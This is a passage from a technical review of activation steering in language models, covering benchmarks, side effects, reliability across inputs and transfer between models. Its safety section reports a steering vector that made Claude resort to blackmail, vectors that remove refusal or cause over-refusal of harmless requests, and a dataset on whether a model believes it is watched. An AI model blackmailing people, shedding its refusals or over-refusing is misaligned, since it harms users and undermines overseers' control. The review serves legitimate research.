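An ordinary average would give the broken text half marks. The harmonic mean gives it zero, but also gives zero to a good answer that steering has failed to change. A low score could therefore mean that a method steers too weakly or that it damages the text. A method that gave perfect answers 12% of the time and scored zero otherwise would average 0.24, about the same as the mean difference in the next table.

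| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | 0.637 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
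| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| SSV (vector trained on likelihood) | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Prompting has its largest lead on the bigger model, which follows instructions better. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 comes close to prompting. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector that is used both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. The vector's dot product with each activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and the largest dot products in a text determine how much of the vector to add.

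Learning a vector by gradient descent doesn't guarantee a good one. Of the two learned vectors, one ranks first among the steering methods and the other, SSV, ranks last. SSV's rank reflects its training set-up more than likelihood losses in general. In the later RePS experiments, a vector trained with the same kind of loss scored 0.788 at layer 20 of the larger model, where SSV had scored 0.024.

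Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects concepts, measuring the chance that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it. Probes reached 0.940 and mean differences 0.942, yet probes were among the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. As with ITI, accurate detection didn't guarantee good steering, although the detection test was easy enough that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

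The task in AxBench is unusual because the model must bring up a concept whether or not it suits the instruction. Prompting is well suited to this because the user can simply tell the model to do so. The ranking might differ for a disposition such as honesty. Bas and Novak, for example, found that steering did as well as prompting on personality traits. But AxBench does show that a mean difference is a poor substitute for an instruction when the goal is to introduce an arbitrary topic.

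### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

The low SAE scores could come from poor labels as well as poor directions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features differently to test whether poor labels explained the low scores.

They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They compared these predictions with the users' tags, discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then clamped the chosen features in Gemma-2-9B and scored the answers with AxBench's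 method.

On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. They still scored lower than prompting, which also improved with the new labels. Leaving out the estimate of each feature's effect on the output made little difference, so better labels seem to explain much of the improvement.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new features had simple topic labels that are easier to express. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the pairs that matched best, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts at random. The new result shows that some SAE features steer well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that choosing a separate strength for each feature helped, but Wu and colleagues report doing the same for each concept.

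Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt its value in production. They see it mainly as a way to check a feature's label, because steered text that matches the label is better evidence for it than the feature's activity on a particular dataset.

### When a steered summary stops being true

Summaries are a good test of side effects because readers can compare them with the original text. Braun and colleagues steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed mean-difference vectors for sentiment, readability, toxicity and topic, mostly from 100 contrast pairs each.

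The next table gives a judge's ratings, from 0 to 1, of 250 summaries at each strength. Positive strengths should make the text simpler.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

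The summaries reach nearly their full gain in simplicity at a steering strength of 0.5, with almost no loss of quality. Above 1, increasing the strength makes them less faithful and less fluent but no simpler. A developer who measured only simplicity would have no reason to prefer 0.5 to 1.5.

As steering strength increases, the model first invents facts that fit the target attribute, then repeats words associated with it. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, summarised an article about Finnair, an airline that had faced criticism over its flights above Ukraine. With steering towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the summary included the false claim that Finnair "was praised" for reassuring passengers. Because the sentence is fluent, a perplexity score would not reveal the error. Braun and colleagues found invented facts more often when steering sentiment than when steering readability, and larger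 models could be steered more strongly before their text degraded.

Prompts asking for the same properties had little effect on quality. In Llama-3.2-1B, a prompt for optimism raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Prompting and steering were about equally effective in larger models.

Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the best balance. In Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one. The researchers chose layers by rule of thumb and didn't search for the best, so a better layer might reduce the damage from steering alone.

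### Measuring eleven side effects together

AxBench would not detect the damage if a vector made the model worse at mathematics but left its answers fluent. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, which measures eleven side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, social bias and refusal. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models, using AxBench's 500 concepts for the less demanding measures and 50 of them for the others.

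The composite loss is the average of the eleven losses, each divided by the range of its scale. A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of ten percentage points. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength at each token. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 out of 2, with a composite loss of 0.12.

Every activation method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When the weights favoured only a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A-PSR may still suit users who want a stronger effect and can accept larger side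 effects.

The next table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on English instructions, with each method at the strength that gave its best AxBench score. All three columns show changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
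| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| SSV | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Mean difference | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

RePS and prompting have nearly the same effect, but RePS reduces relevance four times as much as prompting does, and fluency twelve times as much. The mean difference lowers fluency almost as much as it raises the concept score. Some loss of relevance comes from the task, because an answer that must also discuss something else has less room for the user's question. But prompting has the same task and loses little, so most of the loss from steering was avoidable.

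Methods that learn their interventions generally had better trade-offs than those that compute a direction from activations. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it accounts for the effect on the output. They applied the single-layer methods only at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. The comparison may therefore be unfair to methods that work better at other layers.

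### Changes that fluency scores miss

Steering can make text vaguer or less well argued even when it stays fluent. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using CAA vectors for 11 behaviours, such as preferring immediate rewards.

A judging model first compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and listed every difference it found. The researchers reduced its list of 1,028 differences to 26 properties, then kept the 15 on which the model's judgements agreed well enough with a person's. These included formality, ambiguity, depth of reasoning and the use of evidence.

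Steering produced a statistically significant change in 424 (86%) of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and property. Steered answers were generally more ambiguous and more contradictory, and used more metaphor. None of the 15 properties had a correlation with perplexity above 0.38, so perplexity accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in any of them.

Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of a change, and with up to 1,000 questions per behaviour even a small shift can be significant. Some changes may also be part of the target behaviour. For example, a model that acknowledges its limits will refer to itself more often. The range of changes is still evidence against the fifth premise, that steering leaves other behaviour unchanged.

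Adarsh and colleagues then tried to reverse some of the changes with a second vector. For reasoning depth, they subtracted the average activation on shallow answers from the average on deep ones and added the result alongside the original vector. Across six properties, this method restored about 78% of the affected answers and preserved the intended behaviour in about 93%.

Both figures should be read with caution. The researchers counted the behaviour as preserved if the model still favoured the same one of two answers, even if its preference was much weaker. They also selected answers in which a property had moved from one end of the scale to the other. Some of those answers would probably have become less extreme after any further change to the activations, so a random second vector would be a useful comparison.

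### Steering that diverts attention

One possible cause of lost capability is that steering makes attention heads look at the wrong tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query steering, which adds a vector r to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. The score of token j then changes by

λ r·kⱼ / √d

where λ is the strength, kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in it. Softmax cancels any change that is the same for every token, so query steering can work only by moving attention from some tokens to others.

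In ordinary text, a few tokens receive most of a head's attention. With about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 accounted for 80% of it. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and the shift grew with steering strength.

Preventing all such movement would also prevent steering. When the researchers removed from r the directions along which keys vary most, general ability recovered, but most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP, removes only the directions that best separate focus tokens from the others, and only in the heads most at risk.

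For example, suppose a focus token has the key (3, 0) and two less important tokens have the keys (0, 1) and (0, −1). The query is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (−1, 1). The example leaves out the division by √d.

| Query | Focus token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, (1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Steered, (0, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Steered with SKOP, (1, 1) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

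The first number in each key separates the focus token from the others, so SKOP sets the first number of the steering vector to zero and adds only (0, 1). The head keeps most of its attention on the focus token, and steering still favours the second token over the third.

Across several benchmarks, SKOP reduced the loss of general ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. This is good evidence that diverted attention causes much of the damage in query steering. It is weaker evidence about ordinary steering, where the vector also changes keys, values and MLP inputs. In Cheng and colleagues' refusal experiments, resetting the attention patterns weakened steering only slightly. If diverted attention also harms capability there, resetting the patterns could repair some of the damage while keeping most of the steering effect. Measuring general ability with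 the patterns reset would test this.

### Effects on safety behaviour

A vector built for one purpose can make a model less safe in other ways. Sofroniew and colleagues derived a "desperate" vector from stories about desperation, and steering with it made Claude far more likely to resort to blackmail. Steering can also make a model too cautious, as when clamping made Phi-3 Mini refuse harmless requests.

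Yang and colleagues attribute such effects to entanglement, meaning that steering towards one concept can change another. They cite, among other evidence, Yuxiao Li and colleagues' *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). Entanglement can arise when two directions overlap. Suppose a vector for shorter answers has length 1 and a cosine of −0.2 with the direction for refusal. At strength 10, it moves the activation 2 units away from refusal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of the same length and strength would typically move it only about 0.16 units towards or away from refusal. A developer could test this explanation by removing the overlapping part from the vector and checking whether refusals return.

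SteerScope measures how often the model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In the larger model, methods that did well on most other side effects did not reliably do well on false refusals. A developer therefore can't infer from good fluency and accuracy that refusal still works properly.

The composite score can hide a serious safety problem, so safety measures need their own limits. If unsafe answers rose from 5% to 60% and nothing else changed, the composite would rise by only 0.05, because refusal of harmful requests is one of eleven measures. If a vector made the model refuse less in general, a drop in false refusals could cancel part of that increase.

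Ordinary test prompts can miss the problem too. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries towards toxicity, moderate steering had little effect, probably because of safety training, and strong steering mostly produced repetitive toxic words. But in Llama 3.2 3B, combining moderate steering with a prompt for toxic language increased toxicity sharply, though neither did so alone. A vector that appears harmless on neutral prompts may therefore weaken a model's resistance to harmful ones.

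### Too much strength or the wrong direction?

The fifth premise does not hold in general. The remedy for side effects depends on their cause. Lowering the strength helps if the vector is too large. If the vector also points towards something unwanted, lowering the strength reduces both the side effect and the intended effect.

Reversing the vector helps to distinguish damage caused by its size from damage caused by its direction. If size alone were responsible, adding and subtracting the vector should do similar harm. Yang and colleagues tested this with MMLU on Gemma-2-2B. Some weak vectors slightly improved accuracy, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so direction mattered at low strengths. In the readability experiment, however, fluency fell sharply at strengths of both −2 and 2, which suggests that the steering was too strong.

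Repetition and incoherence mostly fit the second pattern, while changes in related behaviour fit the first. For example, steering Qwen3 32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. The toxicity direction seems to include negativity, and reducing the steering strength wouldn't separate the two.

Even when damage grows with steering strength, it can come from a part of the vector that can be removed. Stronger steering diverted attention more, but SKOP repaired much of the damage without reducing the strength. A developer can check whether removing one component preserves more of the model's ability before accepting a weaker effect.

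## Whether a vector works on other inputs, prompts and models

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many inputs, and an average can rise even if the vector has the opposite effect on some of them. Testing the fourth premise, that a vector has a similar effect on every input, requires measuring the effect on each input separately. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this for a wide range of behaviours in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, then checked whether the vectors still worked when the prompt changed.

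### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues computed CAA vectors for 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most of the datasets come from a collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues generated with a language model. The collection has about 1,000 questions per behaviour and covers topics such as power-seeking, religion, politics and personality. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose the injection layer and 50% for testing. They steered the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion).

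For each question they measured the logit difference m, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line. For these strengths it works out as

s = (1/7) Σₖ αₖ m(αₖ)

where αₖ is the k-th strength and 7 is the sum of the squared strengths. The table shows three invented questions whose logit differences happen to lie exactly on straight lines.

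| Strength α | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −4 | −3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Steerability | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Although the average goes up by 1 for each unit of strength, steering at 1.5 lowers the probability of the target answer on question 3 from 0.73 to 0.38, and the model switches to the answer that the developer wanted to avoid. A dataset's steerability is the average of its questions' steerabilities, so a score of 1 could also come from three questions that each score 1, and only the individual slopes distinguish the two cases.

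### Inputs that move the wrong way

In all 40 datasets, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some of them, meaning that the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable in this way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, found similar results for Llama 2 on 36 datasets. Answers shifted in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

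A vector with no real effect would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, by tiny random amounts. This may be what happened in some of the worst datasets, but in others Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of steerability, one positive and one negative. In those datasets, the vector had real but opposite effects on the two groups of questions.

The format of the answers partly explains this. Suppose one unit of a vector shifts the logit difference by 1 towards the behaviour and by 2 towards the word "Yes". Steerability is then 3 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour and −1 on questions where "No" does. If the two kinds of question are equally common, average steerability is 1 even though half of the questions are anti-steerable.

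Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though their training data had equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" target answers, and of A and B. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". They were easier to steer towards B in a dataset on corrigibility, but towards A in one on self-awareness. Later layers may turn the same vector into a larger change for one token than for another, which balancing the training data wouldn't prevent. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter wouldn't remove the bias either. If the model's preference for an answer is plotted against steering strength, the correction moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

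The answer format explained much of the variance in steerability in some datasets, but in others most of the variance was unexplained. The variance due to answer letters and "Yes" might disappear when a model writes freely, but Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions.

### The behaviour, the questions or the model?

Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models. Rankings from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion also closely matched the Llama and Qwen rankings. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

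However, each dataset combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions, and both models were tested on the same questions. Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons why steering had little effect on some datasets: the examples may be too few or too poor, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or one label may cover several distinct behaviours. They ruled out a badly chosen layer by repeating the layer search on the worst datasets, which almost always gave the same layer.

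Having too few examples is also an unlikely explanation in most cases. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of the training pairs and compared them with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector, so more data of the same kind would barely have changed the vector.

Whether a vector works also seems to depend on the behaviour it targets. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, computed vectors for a love of 16 different animals. Each vector was the average difference between the activations under a system prompt such as "You love cats" and those under a neutral one. In Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, some vectors made the model name the animal as its favourite, but those for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never did. Poorly written prompts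 are unlikely to explain this, because all the prompts made the same kind of request. Blank and colleagues suggest that the model represents some of these preferences too weakly for the vector to have much meaning.

The model can still make a large difference for other methods. *Steering off Course* tested three methods other than CAA on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially from model to model. Two of the methods extract a vector for a task, such as translation, from worked examples, and the third compares the predictions of different layers. The agreement that Tan and colleagues found across four models may therefore not extend to every kind of steering.

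### Predicting failure from the training activations

Braun tested two measures that might help a developer recognise an unreliable vector before using it. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector.

Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each difference. Two other pairs have differences of the same length, (1, 3) and (1, −3), but their mean is only (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each. Most of each difference cancels out in the average, so the mean describes neither pair well.

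Cancellation also shortens the steering vector v, whose length equals the average of ‖Δᵢ‖cos(Δᵢ, v), where Δᵢ is the difference for pair i. The individual differences were about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets, which implies an average cosine of roughly 0.5, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, which implies an average below 0.25.

The second measure is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun projected each activation onto the vector's direction and calculated

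d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean positions of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are at 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1, with many activations on the wrong side.

Across the 36 datasets, both measures had statistically significant correlations with average steerability and with the share of anti-steerable questions. A developer can therefore use them to help rank vectors before generating any steered text, using activations that CAA already computes. However, the measures can't identify which individual inputs will fail, and the evidence comes from one model at one layer. Braun also notes that agreement and reliability may both result from the model representing the behaviour along a single direction.

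These results connect the fourth premise with the second, that the data recover the behaviour's direction. If the training pairs give different directions, their mean is a compromise, and any constant vector will work better on some inputs than on others. Replacing the vector with a more flexible change to the activations might then help, as might adjusting the strength for each input.

High agreement doesn't mean that a vector will steer well, though. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without an instruction, worked examples and a final answer token. When the prompts contained an instruction but no answer token, the differences agreed so closely that vectors from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. The differences probably agreed because the same instruction appears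 in every prompt and adds the same difference each time, whether or not that difference controls the behaviour. Agreement is therefore comparable only between vectors from the same prompt format.

The vectors from the seven formats had pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Braun infers that the problem is how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same main findings but concludes more cautiously that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

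Vectors from different formats often succeeded on different questions, and for some pairs of formats, the results on individual questions were negatively correlated. At least some questions must therefore be anti-steerable only with certain vectors, and a better choice of vector might help with them. Braun tested every vector on prompts in the original CAA format, which may have put vectors from the other six formats at a disadvantage.

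In Braun's experiments, trained linear classifiers separated the positive and negative activations without overlap, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This doesn't establish that the mean difference missed the right direction, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and a linear classifier with that many weights can separate 1,000 points however they are labeled. Testing the classifiers on new activations would show whether the direction is real.

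### When the prompt changes

In practice, the system prompt and the user's message will differ from the text that produced the vector. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in place of the system prompt or before the user's question. For a dataset on whether the model thinks people are watching it, the added sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite.

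In two of the four prompt changes they tested, they computed the vector with the standard prompt and applied it when the user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they computed it with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it to questions where the user did the opposite. They rescaled all vectors for a behaviour to the same length so that a longer vector wouldn't look better merely because it made a larger change.

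The table gives the rank correlations between steerability in different settings.

| Comparison | Same prompt and changed prompt | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | – |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.69 | – |
| Both models, same prompt | – | 0.77 |
| Both models, changed prompt | – | 0.59 |

A vector that worked well with its original prompt usually worked with a changed one, but on average it had less effect, especially in Qwen. Tan and colleagues measured this loss using relative steerability, which is the original vector's steerability under the new prompt divided by that of a vector computed under the new prompt. For example, if the original vector scores 0.6 under the new prompt and the new vector scores 0.8, relative steerability is 0.75.

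Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts. The correlation between relative steerability and the change in unsteered behaviour was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The relationship is weak but inconvenient, because developers mostly want steering for behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. An instruction that pushes against the target behaviour creates this difference in unsteered behaviour between prompts.

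The change in behaviour was much more strongly related to the direction of the vectors. The more the unsteered model's behaviour differed between two prompts, the lower the cosine similarity between the vectors computed under them, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86. A different direction didn't always mean a much weaker effect, which fits the earlier finding that many vectors can produce the same behaviour.

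Tan and colleagues point out that such tests matter for the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that one direction works everywhere. A smooth curve looks straight over a small enough range, so a vector that works on inputs like its training data is evidence only that the model is approximately linear near those inputs. Changing the prompt tests whether the same direction works more widely, and the results support the hypothesis for some behaviours but not others. The sentences added to the prompts were short and explicit, so the tests don't cover long conversations or documents.

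### Carrying a vector to a larger model

Models of different sizes usually have residual streams of different widths. Gemma 2's activations have 2,304 entries in the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter version, so a vector from the smaller model has to be mapped into the larger model's space before it can be added to the larger model's activations.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fit such a map on paired activations. They run the same text through both models, record the activation h_S in the small model and h_L in the large one at each token, and look for the matrix A and offset p that minimise the average of

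‖A h_S + p − h_L‖

For example, suppose the small model's activations have two numbers and the large model's have three. One token gives (1, 0) in the small model and (1, 0, 1) in the large one. Another gives (0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). If p is zero, these two pairs determine A. A steering vector of (1, −1) in the small model is the first activation minus the second, so A maps it to (1, 0, 1) − (0, 2, 1), or (1, −2, 0). For Gemma, A has more than eight million entries. The researchers fit it on ten million tokens of general text for base models, and on a mixture of chat and general text for chat models.

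A steering vector v is usually a difference between activations. Subtracting one mapped activation from another cancels the offset p, so the mapped vector should be Av. Bello and colleagues instead give Av + p, which would add the same offset to every transferred vector, whatever the behaviour.

A linear map also can't add dimensions, so vectors mapped from the smaller Gemma model span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. If the larger model represents a concept partly in the remaining dimensions, the mapped vector will lack that part.

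Bello and colleagues used 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests to compute a vector for removing refusal. The vector from the small model had about the same effect in the large model as the large model's own vector, and the same was true in the other direction. They had first searched for layers and strengths that worked in both models, and each point on their curves averages only 15 responses.

They also used the multiple-choice tasks from Tan and colleagues to compare transferred vectors with the larger model's own. For most tasks, the logit differences under the two vectors were highly correlated across questions. This is weaker evidence of similar effects than it seems, because at low strengths the question largely determines the logit difference, and at a strength of 0 the correlation would be exactly 1 for any two vectors. Correlating the changes in logit difference that the two vectors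 cause would be a stricter test.

Bello and colleagues also took the smaller model's SAE features for capital letters, dogs and French, and fitted a second map from feature activities directly to the larger model's activations. This map steered more effectively than the map between activations. They had expected this, because an activation may not preserve everything needed to recover the feature. An SAE feature may therefore be easier to transfer to another model than the activation it came from.

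### A map built from the vocabulary

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, map steering vectors from a small model to a large one without recording any activations. Models in the same family usually have the same vocabulary, so Lee and colleagues fit a matrix that maps the token vectors the small model uses to compute logits as closely as possible onto the large model's. They then apply the same matrix to a steering vector, even one from a middle layer.

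It isn't obvious that this should work, because the matrix is fitted only on vectors used at the end of the network. The suggested explanation is that an added vector stays in the residual stream, so directions that favour certain words may keep much of their meaning in earlier layers. When a vector for preferring immediate rewards was moved from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to the 3-billion one, the tokens closest to it included "simpler" and "immediate".

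Researchers moved vectors for the seven CAA behaviours from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion. In most cases, the transferred vectors changed the probability of the target answer about as the larger model's own vectors did. Toxicity vectors also transferred between GPT-2 models of four sizes, mostly with similar reductions in toxicity. The Llama tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the model would write good answers with the transferred vectors.

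The method depends on token vectors being arranged similarly in both models. Lee and colleagues checked this by computing the cosines between thousands of token vectors in each model and comparing them across models. The cosines were highly correlated within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but much less so within Gemma 2. Bello and colleagues still transferred vectors within Gemma 2, using paired activations. A similar arrangement may therefore be sufficient for transfer within a family, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

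Both methods also need to match a layer in one model with a layer in the other. Bello and colleagues choose layers at a similar fraction of each network's depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) instead learns which combinations of layers correspond. It maps an activation h into the other model's space, adds the steering vector v there and maps the result back. If the map there, A, and the map back, B, are both linear, the result is BAh + Bv. Here Bv is the transferred vector, and BAh equals the original activation only if mapping it there and back loses nothing. This method outperformed the alternatives by a wide margin on all three datasets, and matching layers by relative depth came second.

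### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

A fine-tuned model has the same width as the model it came from, so a vector from one can be used in the other without conversion. The vector should keep its effect if fine-tuning has mostly preserved the meaning of the directions. In Llama 3, the arrangements of token vectors in base models and their instruction-tuned versions had a correlation close to 1, which suggests that the meaning is preserved. This is only indirect evidence, because fine-tuning can change the intermediate layers without changing the token vectors.

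Blank and colleagues ran a more direct test in their work on subliminal learning. In a typical case, a "teacher" model with the system prompt "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" copy of the same model picks up the preference when fine-tuned on them. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the student's activations and added it to the original model's activations as a steering vector. The original model then showed the preference much more often. When they reset the student's activations along this direction to the original model's values, the student lost more than half of the preference it had acquired.

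A direction found in a fine-tuned model can therefore work in the model it was tuned from. But this fine-tuning was light, using LoRA on 10,000 short examples. Turning a base model into a chat assistant usually takes far more training, which could change a direction's effect more.

### Between model families

Models from different families usually differ in vocabulary, training data and architecture. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to learn one list of features for both Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model. Each shared feature has a direction in each model, so the list can be used to translate vectors between them. The researchers computed a sycophancy vector in Llama without using the crosscoder, translated it and used it to steer Qwen. They take the transfer as strong evidence that the shared features capture structure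 common to both models, though success with one trait doesn't show how often translation works.

Other results suggest that part of a vector's effect is specific to one model. Blank and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B with OLMo 3 7B, an open model from a different developer, on four animal preferences and six emotions. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured how much this improved its predictions of text that one of the two models had written with the same trait. They expressed the improvement as the percentage drop in average loss per token, so if steering towards happiness lowered the loss from 2.0 to 1.8, the improvement would be 10%.

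Steering reliably helped OLMo and Qwen predict their own text, but helped much less when one predicted the other's. OLMo's vectors worsened its predictions of number sequences from Qwen, and had no effect on its predictions of ordinary Qwen text that openly expressed the trait. The vectors helped in every combination of two OLMo 3 versions, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length.

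Blank and colleagues explain this by dividing a vector's effects into two kinds. A vector for loving cats makes a model mention cats, which would mean the same thing in any model. It also changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, such as particular numbers, in ways that depend on that model's weights. This second effect would explain why student models pick up preferences from number sequences only when they start from the same weights as their teacher. The account explains the result on ordinary text less well, because happy text from Qwen should become more likely when OLMo is steered towards happiness. Differences in writing style between the two models may have hidden the effect.

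The experiment didn't move any vector between models, so it doesn't contradict the crosscoder result. But it means a translated vector could reproduce the intended behaviour in a new model and still have different side effects there, so a developer would have to measure them again.

Tests of transfer also need to rule out effects that any vector of the same size would have, since a transferred vector that stops a model from refusing might only have disrupted the model. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits linear maps between model families and compares each steering direction with three controls of the same length: a random direction, a perpendicular one, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. It counts an effect as specific to the direction only if every control produces less than half of that effect.

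## Steering only when needed, and steering several behaviours at once

A constant steering vector changes the activations in the same way for every input, although some inputs need no change and others respond in the wrong direction. A program could instead decide, for each input, whether to steer, how strongly, and at which tokens. To decide, it has to measure something about the current activations, so it needs a detector as well as a steering vector.

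### A gate that reads the prompt

Adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a gate that controls when the vector is applied.

1. Record activations on harmful and harmless prompts, average them over each prompt's tokens, and use PCA to find the direction in which they vary most. This is the condition vector c.
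2. Compute a behaviour vector v in a similar way, from instructions followed by the opening words of a refusal or of a helpful answer.
3. Search for the layer and the similarity threshold that best separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones.
4. When a new prompt arrives, measure the similarity between its activation h at that layer and the projection of h onto c.
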